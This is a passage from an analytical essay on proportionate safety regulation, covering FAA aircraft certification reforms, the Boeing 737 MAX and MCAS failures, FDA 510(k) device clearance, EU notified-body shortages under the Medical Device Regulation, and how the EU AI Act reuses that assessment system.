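The FAA's answer is what it calls the safety continuum. The agency requires more evidence when a crash could hurt more people, especially people who cannot judge the risk themselves, and less when pilots mainly risk their own lives. Dourado describes the levels roughly as follows.

| Aircraft | What the design must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Airliners | FAA type certificate, with catastrophic failures limited to about one per billion flight hours |
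| Small airplanes | FAA type certificate under Part 23 |
| Light-sport aircraft | Industry standard, with the maker declaring compliance |
| Amateur-built aircraft | No particular design standard |
| Ultralights under 254 pounds | No particular design standard, registration or pilot training |

Dourado contrasts this with nuclear regulation, where a 5-watt university reactor in Texas falls under the same licensing framework as reactors that generate electricity.

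The continuum is a form of proportionality, but the FAA also defends it on the grounds that overly strict certification can reduce safety by keeping better equipment out of airplanes. In its 2018 fact sheet, the agency conceded that "real and perceived barriers" in its own rules made safety improvements difficult. Light aircraft had 209 fatal accidents in 2017, killing 347 people.

The first remedy was a simpler approval process for angle-of-attack indicators. It worked well enough that the FAA extended it in July 2016 to a broad class of optional equipment, according to the agency's *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction*. The policy, called NORSEE (for "non-required safety enhancing equipment"), can cover traffic and terrain warnings, attitude indicators, fire extinguishing systems and autopilots.

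The law lets the airplane fly without any of this equipment, so a device that stops working usually leaves the pilot no worse off than if it had never been installed. It is therefore sensible to require less proof that the device will never fail. This reasoning is weaker for a device that can mislead the pilot or move the controls. An autopilot that pushes the nose down near the ground could kill someone, so the FAA still has to consider how each device might fail.

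### Twice the safety at half the cost

NORSEE did not change the rules for new designs. In 2013 the FAA's advisory committee proposed rewriting those rules, Part 23, to double safety and halve the cost of certification. Congress ordered the agency to finish the rewrite by December 15, 2015. The FAA finished a year late, and the new rules took effect on August 30, 2017.

The rewrite replaced most prescriptive rules with performance-based ones. For example, 32 rules about the design and placement of instruments and equipment became one, which generally requires markings to be conspicuous and to show clearly what each instrument does. For crash protection, the idea was to specify the forces occupants must be able to survive. The FAA's small airplane chief told AOPA that a 40-knot airplane might meet that requirement with airbags alone, while a faster one would also need crash-tested seats.

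Makers still have to prove that they achieve the result. They can follow a standard written by ASTM International, whose committee includes manufacturers and regulators. They can also propose their own method or keep using the old rules.

The FAA made the standard stricter on loss of control and icing, where it thought pilots needed more protection. New airplanes must have better stall characteristics and clearer stall warnings, and twin-engine airplanes must meet a further requirement to prevent loss of control. Makers must also account for supercooled large drops, a kind of freezing rain or drizzle that can quickly coat a wing with ice. They can either show that the airplane flies safely in these conditions, or give the pilot a way to detect them and show that the airplane can avoid or escape them.

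The FAA's estimates suggest that the stricter requirements were good value. The agency expected the stall and spin requirements to cost $0.8 million and put the rule's safety benefits at $17.9 million, or $6.1 million when discounted at 7 percent a year. It expected the other changes to cost $3.1 million and save $9.9 million, or $4.9 million after discounting. The rewrite's estimated benefits therefore exceeded its costs, but savings of less than $10 million for a whole industry are hard to reconcile with a promise to halve certification costs.

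### What happened after the rewrite

By July 28, 2020, nearly three years after the new rules took effect, the FAA had not completed any type certificates under them, though 11 were in progress. It had approved 11 modifications to existing airplanes. GAO describes one that let owners replace old vacuum-driven instruments with electronic ones that are less likely to fail.

GAO found that some reviews took longer than before. One applicant waited two years for the FAA to accept its method of showing compliance. Staff at one office said an applicant had needed ten times as much documentation as under the old rules, because there was no clear guide to which industry standards satisfied which regulations. The FAA had reassigned the person who coordinated its review of those standards. Between early 2018 and September 2020, the agency did not accept or reject any standards, while ASTM published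 four updates.

Some of these problems arose because the system was new, but others are inherent in performance-based rules, which leave the reviewer to judge what counts as safe enough instead of settling it in advance as prescriptive rules do. Some FAA staff and companies told GAO that they also checked designs against the old rules in case they had missed something. Staff also worried that companies modifying an airplane later may not know what their changes could undermine, because the original maker's method may be a trade secret.

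Some manufacturers supported the new rules. One company developing an electric aircraft that takes off vertically said it would have sought certification abroad first if the United States had kept the old system.

GAO's main criticism was that the FAA couldn't tell whether the rewrite was working, because it had set no measures for safety, cost or innovation. The FAA has since fixed several of the practical problems, partly by publishing a table in March 2022 that links each regulation to the relevant standards. But GAO still considered its recommendation on measures open when it last updated its assessment in November 2024. The FAA was counting new standards and innovative projects, and said it could identify accidents involving particular aircraft types but that data on the cost of regulation would be hard to get.

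So nobody knows whether the rewrite made certification cheaper, let alone halved its cost. Accident totals will not show soon whether it improved safety either, because new designs make up a tiny part of a fleet that is decades old. Optional equipment should affect those totals sooner, since owners can add it to the airplanes they already have.

The best-documented improvement is in experimental aircraft, which Part 23 does not cover. General Aviation News' *Number of fatal homebuilt accidents fall to historic lows* (2019) reported 44 fatal accidents in the year to September 2018, the fourth consecutive annual fall. AVweb's *Experimental Aircraft Show Improved Safety Stats* gives 37 for the year to September 2024, including 29 in home-built aircraft. These figures are counts, not rates. The fall did not come from a stricter design standard, and the association for home-builders credits its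 own safety programs.

Certification is still slow enough to worry Congress. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a bill meant to improve the process, including for new kinds of aircraft that have no agreed standards yet.

### Drawing owners away from home-built aircraft

The FAA's latest reform, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), known as MOSAIC, targets avoidance of certification by greatly expanding the light-sport category. Under the earlier rules, a light-sport airplane could weigh no more than 1,320 pounds in most cases, carry two people and fly at up to 120 knots. MOSAIC removes the weight limit and allows airplanes with four seats, retractable landing gear and electric motors. DLA Piper (2025) explains that makers still do not need a type certificate. The FAA reviews their declarations, carries out audits and decides which industry standards to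 accept.

AIN's *FAA Announces Final Mosaic Rule at EAA AirVenture Oshkosh Event* (2025) reports that the FAA hopes people who would otherwise choose an experimental aircraft will buy a light-sport one instead. Dourado estimates that home-built aircraft fly about six times as many hours as light-sport ones, so even a partial shift could save lives. The looser rule would then make flying safer by making the approved aircraft more attractive.

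But the rule may also attract people who would have bought a certified airplane. Suppose that light-sport flying is twice as deadly per hour as certified flying, and home-built flying is four times as deadly, which roughly matches the estimates above. Moving an hour of flying from home-built to light-sport aircraft would then prevent twice as many deaths as moving an hour from certified to light-sport aircraft would cause. MOSAIC would reduce deaths as long as fewer than two hours moved from certified aircraft for each hour that moved from home-built aircraft.

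That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because home-built aircraft are only a tenth of the fleet. If every aircraft flew the same number of hours and a tenth of home-built flying moved up to the light-sport category, the gain would disappear if about 2 percent of all other flying moved down to it. But much of the difference in risk comes from the pilots, who keep their skills when they change airplanes. Someone who replaces a 40-year-old certified airplane with a new light-sport one that has a stall warning and a modern autopilot may well be safer.

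Some enthusiasts go further and argue that factory-built airplanes do not need type certificates, because home-built ones fly acceptably without them. Hoeltken replies that each new home-built airplane must complete 25 hours of test flying, or 40 if its engine and propeller are not a certified combination. Five hundred airplanes built from one popular kit would therefore accumulate at least 12,500 test hours, compared with perhaps 200 to 300 for certifying the same design once. Home-builders do this testing unpaid, but a manufacturer could not afford to pay test pilots for 25 hours on every airplane it sold. MOSAIC requires neither that much testing of each airplane nor an FAA review of the evidence for the design.

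Hoeltken is right that the home-built record cannot justify MOSAIC, but his own examples show that the test hours are less useful than their total suggests. Most builders are not trained test pilots. Owners of one kit design recorded best gliding speeds from 80 to 95 knots because the position of an air pressure sensor distorted their readings. Early examples of another design, the Long-EZ, tended to pitch nose-down in rain if the builder had shaped the small front wing accurately. Some badly built ones did not, so their owners found nothing wrong in testing. The home-built record is also not very good, which is a simpler objection to the enthusiasts.

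The FAA itself relies mainly on the record of light-sport aircraft, which is more relevant because companies built them under the same system of declarations. But that record comes from small, slow airplanes. The earlier rules required a light-sport airplane to stall at no more than 45 knots with its flaps up. The FAA first proposed raising this limit to 54 knots, partly because only 7 of 501 light-sport landing accidents had been fatal. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet* gives the final limit as 61 knots with the flaps down for landing. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an airplane touching down at the new limit has at least 80 percent more energy per pound to absorb in a crash than one at the old limit, and the old accident figures are weak evidence of how people will fare in those crashes.

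MOSAIC also makes manufacturers' safety directives optional for owners of light-sport aircraft, who used to have to follow them. The FAA can still issue binding directives of its own, but it has to learn of the problem and act on it.

The new certification rules have applied only since July 24, 2026, too recently for accident data to show an effect. The FAA's earlier experience suggests that manufacturers' declarations of compliance could be a weak point. In 2010 it assessed 14 light-sport manufacturers and found that most of the facilities could not fully substantiate their claims to have met the industry standards. It concluded that it needed to be more involved than it had planned, and started regular audits. These manufacturers were declaring compliance for small two-seaters, whereas the 737 MAX, on which Boeing did much of the FAA's checking, is an airliner.

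## When lighter approval removed real protection

Boeing did not have to show that the whole 737 MAX met the latest FAA rules, because the agency approved it in March 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. Two of the airplanes crashed within two years of the model entering service, killing 346 people. Official investigators found that Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the approval process. The process had left out checks that would probably have found the fault.

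Derivative approval of this kind, in which the regulator examines mainly what is new, usually makes sense. A company that fits a new thermostat to an approved gas heater should have to test the thermostat, but repeating the carbon monoxide test on the same burner would normally waste money. The repeat test is needed if the new thermostat holds the burner at a low flame it never used before, at which it gives off more carbon monoxide, but nobody will order the test unless someone notices this change.

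The person best placed to notice that a change needs fuller approval works for the company that would pay for it. Suppose approval costs $2 million for a small change and $50 million for a large one. The company saves $48 million if the regulator classifies a change as small rather than large, and the regulator relies largely on the company's description to decide.

Small changes also add up. The MAX was the 737's twelfth derivative. If each derivative had kept 90 percent of the previous version, with changes falling at random, only 28 percent of the original design would have remained in the MAX.

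### An amendment to a 1967 design

Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the changed parts of an airplane and any areas the change affects must ordinarily meet the standards in force when the maker applies for approval. The maker can use older standards if the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical.

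The last exception is a kind of proportionality test, and Boeing used it to avoid installing a modern crew alerting system on the MAX. Such systems show pilots what has failed and help them decide which warning to deal with first, and new airliner types have commonly had them since 1982. The FAA accepted that fitting one would be impractical and too expensive. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. The report's language is harsher than that of the technical reviews, but it draws on internal Boeing documents and interviews.

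The FAA also asked experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its staff in a review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found a more basic gap in the rule. It covered the effects of changes on unchanged parts, but not the reverse. Both crashes began with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had not changed these sensors from the previous 737, and the new flight-control software did not affect them, but they did affect the software.

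FAA guidance on when a change is big enough to need a new certificate focused on large structural alterations. New software or a different role for the pilots did not qualify as substantial under this guidance.

### The price of simulator training

Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

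The program's chief engineer told the House committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading to check against the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training.

### A system that grew during development

The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made the airplane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The airplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

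In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance suggested that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test, though the company was not legally required to.

The following June, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". The employees agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabilizer.

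The original MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also activated at low speed, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect. The new version could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at a time, up from about 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

Within hours of that decision, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and agency officials agreed. They did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

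The four-second assumption mattered more after the redesign. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees if the pilot reacted in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. The international reviewers could find no study that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and airline pilots had reacted much more slowly in NASA research.

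The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread its description across several documents that went to different groups within the agency, and had not updated some of them for the low-speed version. A summary of the hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The international reviewers believed that, with full information, FAA specialists would probably have asked for a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. The reviewers made this judgment in hindsight, but people inside Boeing had raised some of the same concerns at the time.

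### Company staff who checked for the regulator

Many of those people were authorized representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf. One had agreed with the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. Another asked in 2015 whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activations, but colleagues dismissed those concerns. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test. The House committee found no sign that the representatives passed any of this on to the FAA.

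In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA at first delegated about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and delegated more as the work went on, including safety documents about MCAS. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and also had to make the decisions the agency had not delegated.

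Delegation is common around the world, and the international reviewers did not think it unsafe in itself. The American system relied heavily on delegation, and in the decade before their review, American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a blog post in favor of delegation, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. The agency could not repeat all of Boeing's work at a reasonable cost, but it needed enough specialists to choose which parts to repeat.

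More FAA staff would not have solved everything. The House committee also describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, in one case over lightning protection on the 787.

### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings soon after takeoff from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The same fault had occurred on the airplane the day before. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, had told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, but the captain did not mention this in the maintenance log.

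The MAX was supposed to have an alert for sensors that disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet because of a software error, which Boeing found in 2017 but did not tell airlines about until after the crash.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA told pilots to follow an existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The agency let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

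Based on Southwest's contract, the training that Boeing avoided would have cost roughly $1 million per airplane, or about $400 million for the nearly 400 delivered before the grounding. If each life is worth $10 million, close to the value American transport officials used at the time, the deaths alone represent a loss of about $3.5 billion. The training would have been worth its cost if it had lowered the chance of such a loss by about 11 percentage points. But simulator sessions would have helped only if they covered MCAS failures, and Boeing had concealed the system from pilots. Making the software compare the two sensors already on the airplane would have been a more reliable protection, and probably a cheaper one.

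FAA (2021), the agency's account of its review of the grounded airplane, lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two problems. The revised software compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Pilots now need simulator training.

### The 2020 law and later reviews

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires airliner makers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail, and to report changes as the design develops. The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behavior before it delegates decisions on a critical new system. The FAA must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the law penalizes managers who interfere with those employees.

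The Act set a December 2022 deadline for certifying airliners without a modern alerting system. Two more versions of the MAX missed it, and Congress exempted them that month in return for other safety improvements. The original exception may have been a mistake, but replacing the system on those two models would have left airlines with different cockpits for nearly identical airplanes.

The FAA has been slower to change the Changed Product Rule, which covers derivative models. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old models, and that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general still lists the one to update the rule as open.

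Most recent reviews of delegation concern whether each airplane leaving the factory matches the approved design. The FAA took over the final check from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to return it in 2023, and that the inspector general found they had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That October, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the agency's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective".

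The FAA's next attempt was more careful. In May 2025 it renewed, for three years, Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf. From September, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the final certificates for some MAX and 787 airplanes in alternating weeks. After eight months the agency found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks (FAA, 2026), and it returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026.

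Alternating weeks is a much better test than three inspections, because both groups saw airplanes from the same production lines. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them, and a few months would probably not reveal a difference in how often the two groups missed rare faults. The comparison also covers only finished airplanes, so it provides no evidence about whether company staff would now report a dangerous design.

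Some problems from the original certification have reappeared in other equipment. In April 2026 the inspector general reported on a MAX engine feature that limits damage after a bird strike but twice filled airplanes with smoke in 2023. Simulators did not adequately reproduce the feature or the smoke, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*. The FAA agreed to the inspector general's recommendations. The inspector general is now auditing how the agency supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

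### Medical devices cleared as equivalent

American regulators use derivative approval far more often for medical devices. The riskiest devices ordinarily need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide evidence, often from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. For most other devices that need a review, the maker only has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This route, called 510(k) clearance, is much quicker. In 1996 the Supreme Court cited averages of 1,200 hours of FDA work for a full review and 20 for a clearance.

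When Congress created the system in 1976, it let existing devices stay on sale, and makers could compare new products with these older devices, whose safety the FDA had never assessed. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, concluded in 2011 that clearance was therefore not a finding that a device was safe and effective.

The best-known failure is the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that turns in a metal cup. Congress had intended devices of this kind to go through full review eventually, but the FDA had not yet required it. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, obtained clearance in 2005 without a clinical trial of the implant. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the equivalence claims behind that clearance through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some of those devices had failed so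 often that surgeons stopped using them.

The metal surfaces of DePuy's ASR hips could shed particles that damaged muscle and bone. DePuy recalled the hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one. British data showed that roughly 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. The British benchmark was no more than 10 percent within ten years. If a similar share of all ASR patients needed another operation within five years, that would be about 12,000 people.

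The problem was wider than one brand. *Failure Rates of Stemmed Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacements* (Smith, Dieppe and colleagues, 2012) draws on records of about 400,000 operations in England and Wales. Among younger women, 6.1 percent of metal-on-metal hips with a large head needed replacement within five years, compared with 1.6 percent of hips with a smaller metal head and a plastic lining.

A clinical trial could have found the ASR's problem, but only if it ran long enough. With 300 patients in each group, a five-year failure rate of 13 percent would mean about 39 repeat operations, compared with about 6 at a more normal 2 percent. A one-year trial might have missed the difference. Requiring five years of results for every new hip would delay good designs too, so a patient register is a useful alternative. Australia's register showed unusually high failure rates for the ASR by 2007, and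 DePuy withdrew it there in 2009. The United States had no national register at the time.

It is harder to say whether cleared devices are more dangerous in general. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought a device could cause serious harm or death. Cleared devices accounted for 71 percent and fully reviewed ones for 19 percent. But the FDA clears many more devices than it fully reviews, so those shares do not show which kind is more likely to be recalled.

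Dubin and colleagues (2021) did compare rates, in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, and found the opposite. Among devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, about 11 percent of those cleared and 27 percent of those fully reviewed had a recall. This does not mean that full review makes devices worse, because the FDA reserves it for products that are more dangerous when they fail, such as heart valves, and makers may recall those more readily. Neither study can show how many recalls a fuller review of the cleared devices would have prevented.

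Rogers' study of device types for which the FDA eased its requirements also found no measurable rise in deaths or serious injuries. The FDA had chosen those types after years of experience with them. With the ASR XL, the maker chose what to compare it with, and the FDA had little experience of how that design performed.

### Checks before cutting a requirement

A regulator who wants to drop a requirement should find out what failure it was meant to catch. A test that every product passes may be useless, or it may be the reason firms fix their products before they apply. The regulator can check by submitting faulty products on purpose. If gas heaters must be tested by two laboratories and the first catches nearly all the faulty ones, the regulator can probably drop the second test.

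The next question is whether anything else would catch the failure. If two independent checks each miss 10 percent of faults, removing one makes undetected faults ten times as common. But if both rely on the same mistaken assumption, the second adds much less protection than it appears to. Several of the MAX's protections depended on Boeing's account of MCAS and on pilots reacting quickly, so they failed together.

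Regulators should be most suspicious when the saving depends on the applicant's own description of a change. They can treat a change as large until the applicant proves otherwise, or audit a random sample of descriptions. Penalties alone would have to be very high to deter false descriptions. In the example where calling a change small saves $48 million, if audits catch one false description in ten and the firm must then pay for the full tests, the fine would have to exceed $432 million to remove the incentive to lie.

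Finally, a regulator needs to know whether it could reverse the cut if harm appeared. An owner can switch off most optional cockpit equipment, but removing a hip implant requires surgery. Reversal also requires data that would reveal the harm and an agency willing to act on it, and the FAA was not willing in December 2018. It is safer to cut a requirement for some products first and compare the results, as the FAA did with alternating weeks, and to keep enough specialists to bring the requirement back.

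An FAA proposal from June 2026 would probably pass most of these checks. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* that the agency wants to write approvals it frequently grants to individual airliners into the general standards. Makers would still have to meet the technical conditions but would no longer need a separate decision each time. The main risk is losing reviews that sometimes lead an engineer to notice that a new design differs from earlier ones, so the FAA would need another way to identify such designs.

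## Europe's shortage of assessors, from medical devices to AI

A requirement that is worth its cost in principle can still do harm if there are too few assessors to carry it out. People then wait months for products they need, even though the check itself takes days.

Waiting times also rise faster than the workload. Suppose a laboratory can test *c* gas heaters a year and makers submit *n*, at irregular intervals. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to result is 1/(*c* − *n*) years. A laboratory that can test 100 heaters and receives 80 takes 18 days on average. If a new requirement adds a fifth to the work on each heater, the laboratory can test only about 83, and the average rises to about 110 days, six times as long. If makers submit more heaters than the laboratory can test, the queue keeps growing.

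When the European Union tightened its rules for medical devices, it considered little more than the price of the extra work and so missed most of the burden. Its law on AI relies on the same kind of assessor as those rules.

### Private companies that approve products

Conformity assessment is the European procedure for checking that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. A product that passes gets a CE mark, and its maker can sell it throughout the EU. Makers of simple devices such as bandages do the check themselves. For a pacemaker or an artificial hip, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body. This is an organization, usually a private company, that a national government has authorized to assess certain products and has reported ("notified") to the European Commission. Some American plans for AI would also use licensed private assessors.

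The assessor examines the maker's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. For riskier devices, it also examines the evidence for the design. Much of this work relies on harmonised standards, which European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

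The maker chooses its notified body and pays the fees, so assessors competing for customers have a reason to be lenient. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal-on-metal hip with the same flaws as recalled models, and found an assessor willing to approve it. A shortage weakens the incentive to be lenient, because assessors with plenty of work have less need to keep any one customer. But it also lets them charge more and turn away small firms.

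### The breast implant scandal and the 2017 regulation

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, but its inspectors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they came. French regulators stopped sales in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had the implants. The EU's highest court later held that the law then in force had not generally obliged assessors to make surprise visits or examine the implants themselves.

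The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a surprise audit at least once every five years. It also requires more clinical evidence for implants and makes it much harder to win approval by claiming that a device is equivalent to a competitor's. The surprise audits are meant to catch what PIP did, and they add little to an assessor's workload. The clinical requirements take far more work, but they address a different failure, the one behind the hip implants that American regulators cleared without a trial.

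Two further decisions created the queue. Every notified body had to qualify again under stricter rules, and devices already on sale needed new certificates. Covering old products avoids the problem of the exempt coal plants, but tens of thousands of certificates then needed replacing when few assessors could do the work. By 2020, three years after the law passed, governments had designated only 18 notified bodies under it, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the assessors' own association.

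### Applications, certificates and waiting times

The best figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys every notified body for the Commission. The totals below are cumulative from the start of the new system. The number of bodies includes any that assess only diagnostic tests, but the other columns exclude those tests.

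| Date | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it does not give the backlog, because the applications include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, as well as applications that makers withdrew or assessors refused, and one application can lead to several certificates. Chen (2026), in *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027*, treats a similar gap as a sign of acute stress. The trend is more informative. In the year to February 2026, the assessors issued about 5,800 certificates and received about 4,400 applications, so the queue has probably stopped growing, although a few bodies changed how they count.

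Applicants still wait a long time for a certificate. The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked certifying bodies how long they take from signing a contract to issuing a new certificate. Among those that had issued certificates covering both the quality system and the product, about half take 13 to 18 months and another 41 percent take longer. About a third of applicants also wait more than two months for the contract.

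Manufacturers account for part of the wait. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, the file spends 58 percent of the time with the manufacturer and 42 percent with the notified body. Only 14 of the 52 bodies that assess devices told the Austrian institute that more than half of their submissions arrive complete. More staff would shorten the assessors' part of the wait, but clearer instructions about what to submit might help nearly as much and cost less.

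The number of assessors is also a poor measure of their capacity. At the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates, while half had issued 68 or fewer. Each assessor may assess only the kinds of device its government has authorized it for, and the most common reason for refusal was that the applicant had chosen an assessor not authorized for the device. Assessors cited their own lack of resources in only about 6 percent of refusals, but a shortage mostly makes applicants wait, so it would hardly show up in a count of refusals.

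### Deadlines, lost products and safety

The EU has had to postpone the regulation repeatedly. It was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU delayed it to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Certificates under the old law were supposed to expire by May 2024. In October 2022 makers still held more than 20,000 of them, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 under the new regulation. In 2023 the EU extended the old certificates until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

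To get that extension, a maker had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024, so firms could not simply use the extra time to put off the work. Applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June of that year, and regulators learned how many devices were coming.

Some products have disappeared anyway. More than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges in response to the new rules, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, reported in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. In 2022, the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe had found that a similar share were planning to. Companies have an interest in blaming the law, though, and they drop old products in most years. A smaller range may also mean only that a hospital chooses among eight kinds of catheter instead of ten. The loss is more serious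 when no substitute exists, and children's heart specialists have warned about rarely used catheters for newborns, which have few sales to cover the cost of a certificate.

Nobody has measured the gain in safety. That would require comparing injuries from devices under the old and new rules, but many old devices are still on sale under the extensions. The European device database was also years late, and the part for reporting serious incidents was not among those that became compulsory in May 2026. Surprise audits plausibly deter fraud, and better clinical evidence plausibly keeps some bad implants off the market. The refusals are not evidence of either effect, because about 3 percent of applications were refused and most of the recorded reasons were administrative.

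In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and assessors would instead review devices periodically according to their risk. The proposal would also reduce fees for the smallest firms. Ending routine renewals seems worthwhile, since assessors already audit manufacturers every year and could spend the time saved on devices that nobody has assessed under the new rules.

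### How the AI Act uses the same system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and puts most of its other requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. One group of high-risk systems is tied to products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts. A system belongs to this group if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The other group is a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and access to essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit.

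Makers of high-risk AI systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an adequate level of accuracy and security. They will also need a quality management system. The product determines who checks that they meet these requirements.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, policing and most other listed uses | The maker |
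| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The maker if it follows harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

For most of the listed uses, the AI Act requires self-certification rather than prior approval, and national authorities can investigate and impose fines afterward. A shortage of notified bodies therefore cannot delay a hiring tool, though it can delay medical devices that contain AI, which already wait in the queue for device certificates.

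The maker of a system on the list can also argue that it is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a human decision or improves work that a person has finished. Software that puts job applications into a common format could qualify. The exception never covers systems that profile people, such as software that ranks applicants.

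The company makes this judgment itself. As Digital Magazin's *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung* points out, it has a strong incentive to place its product in a lower class, as Boeing did when it described its flight-control software as an addition to an existing system. As a safeguard, the Act requires the company to document its reasoning and register the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but legislators kept a shorter version. Keeping it seems proportionate, because filling in a form costs little and authorities can use the database to choose cases to audit. Companies have had little official help with the judgment. The Commission published draft guidelines on it only in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

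### Why the cost estimates differ

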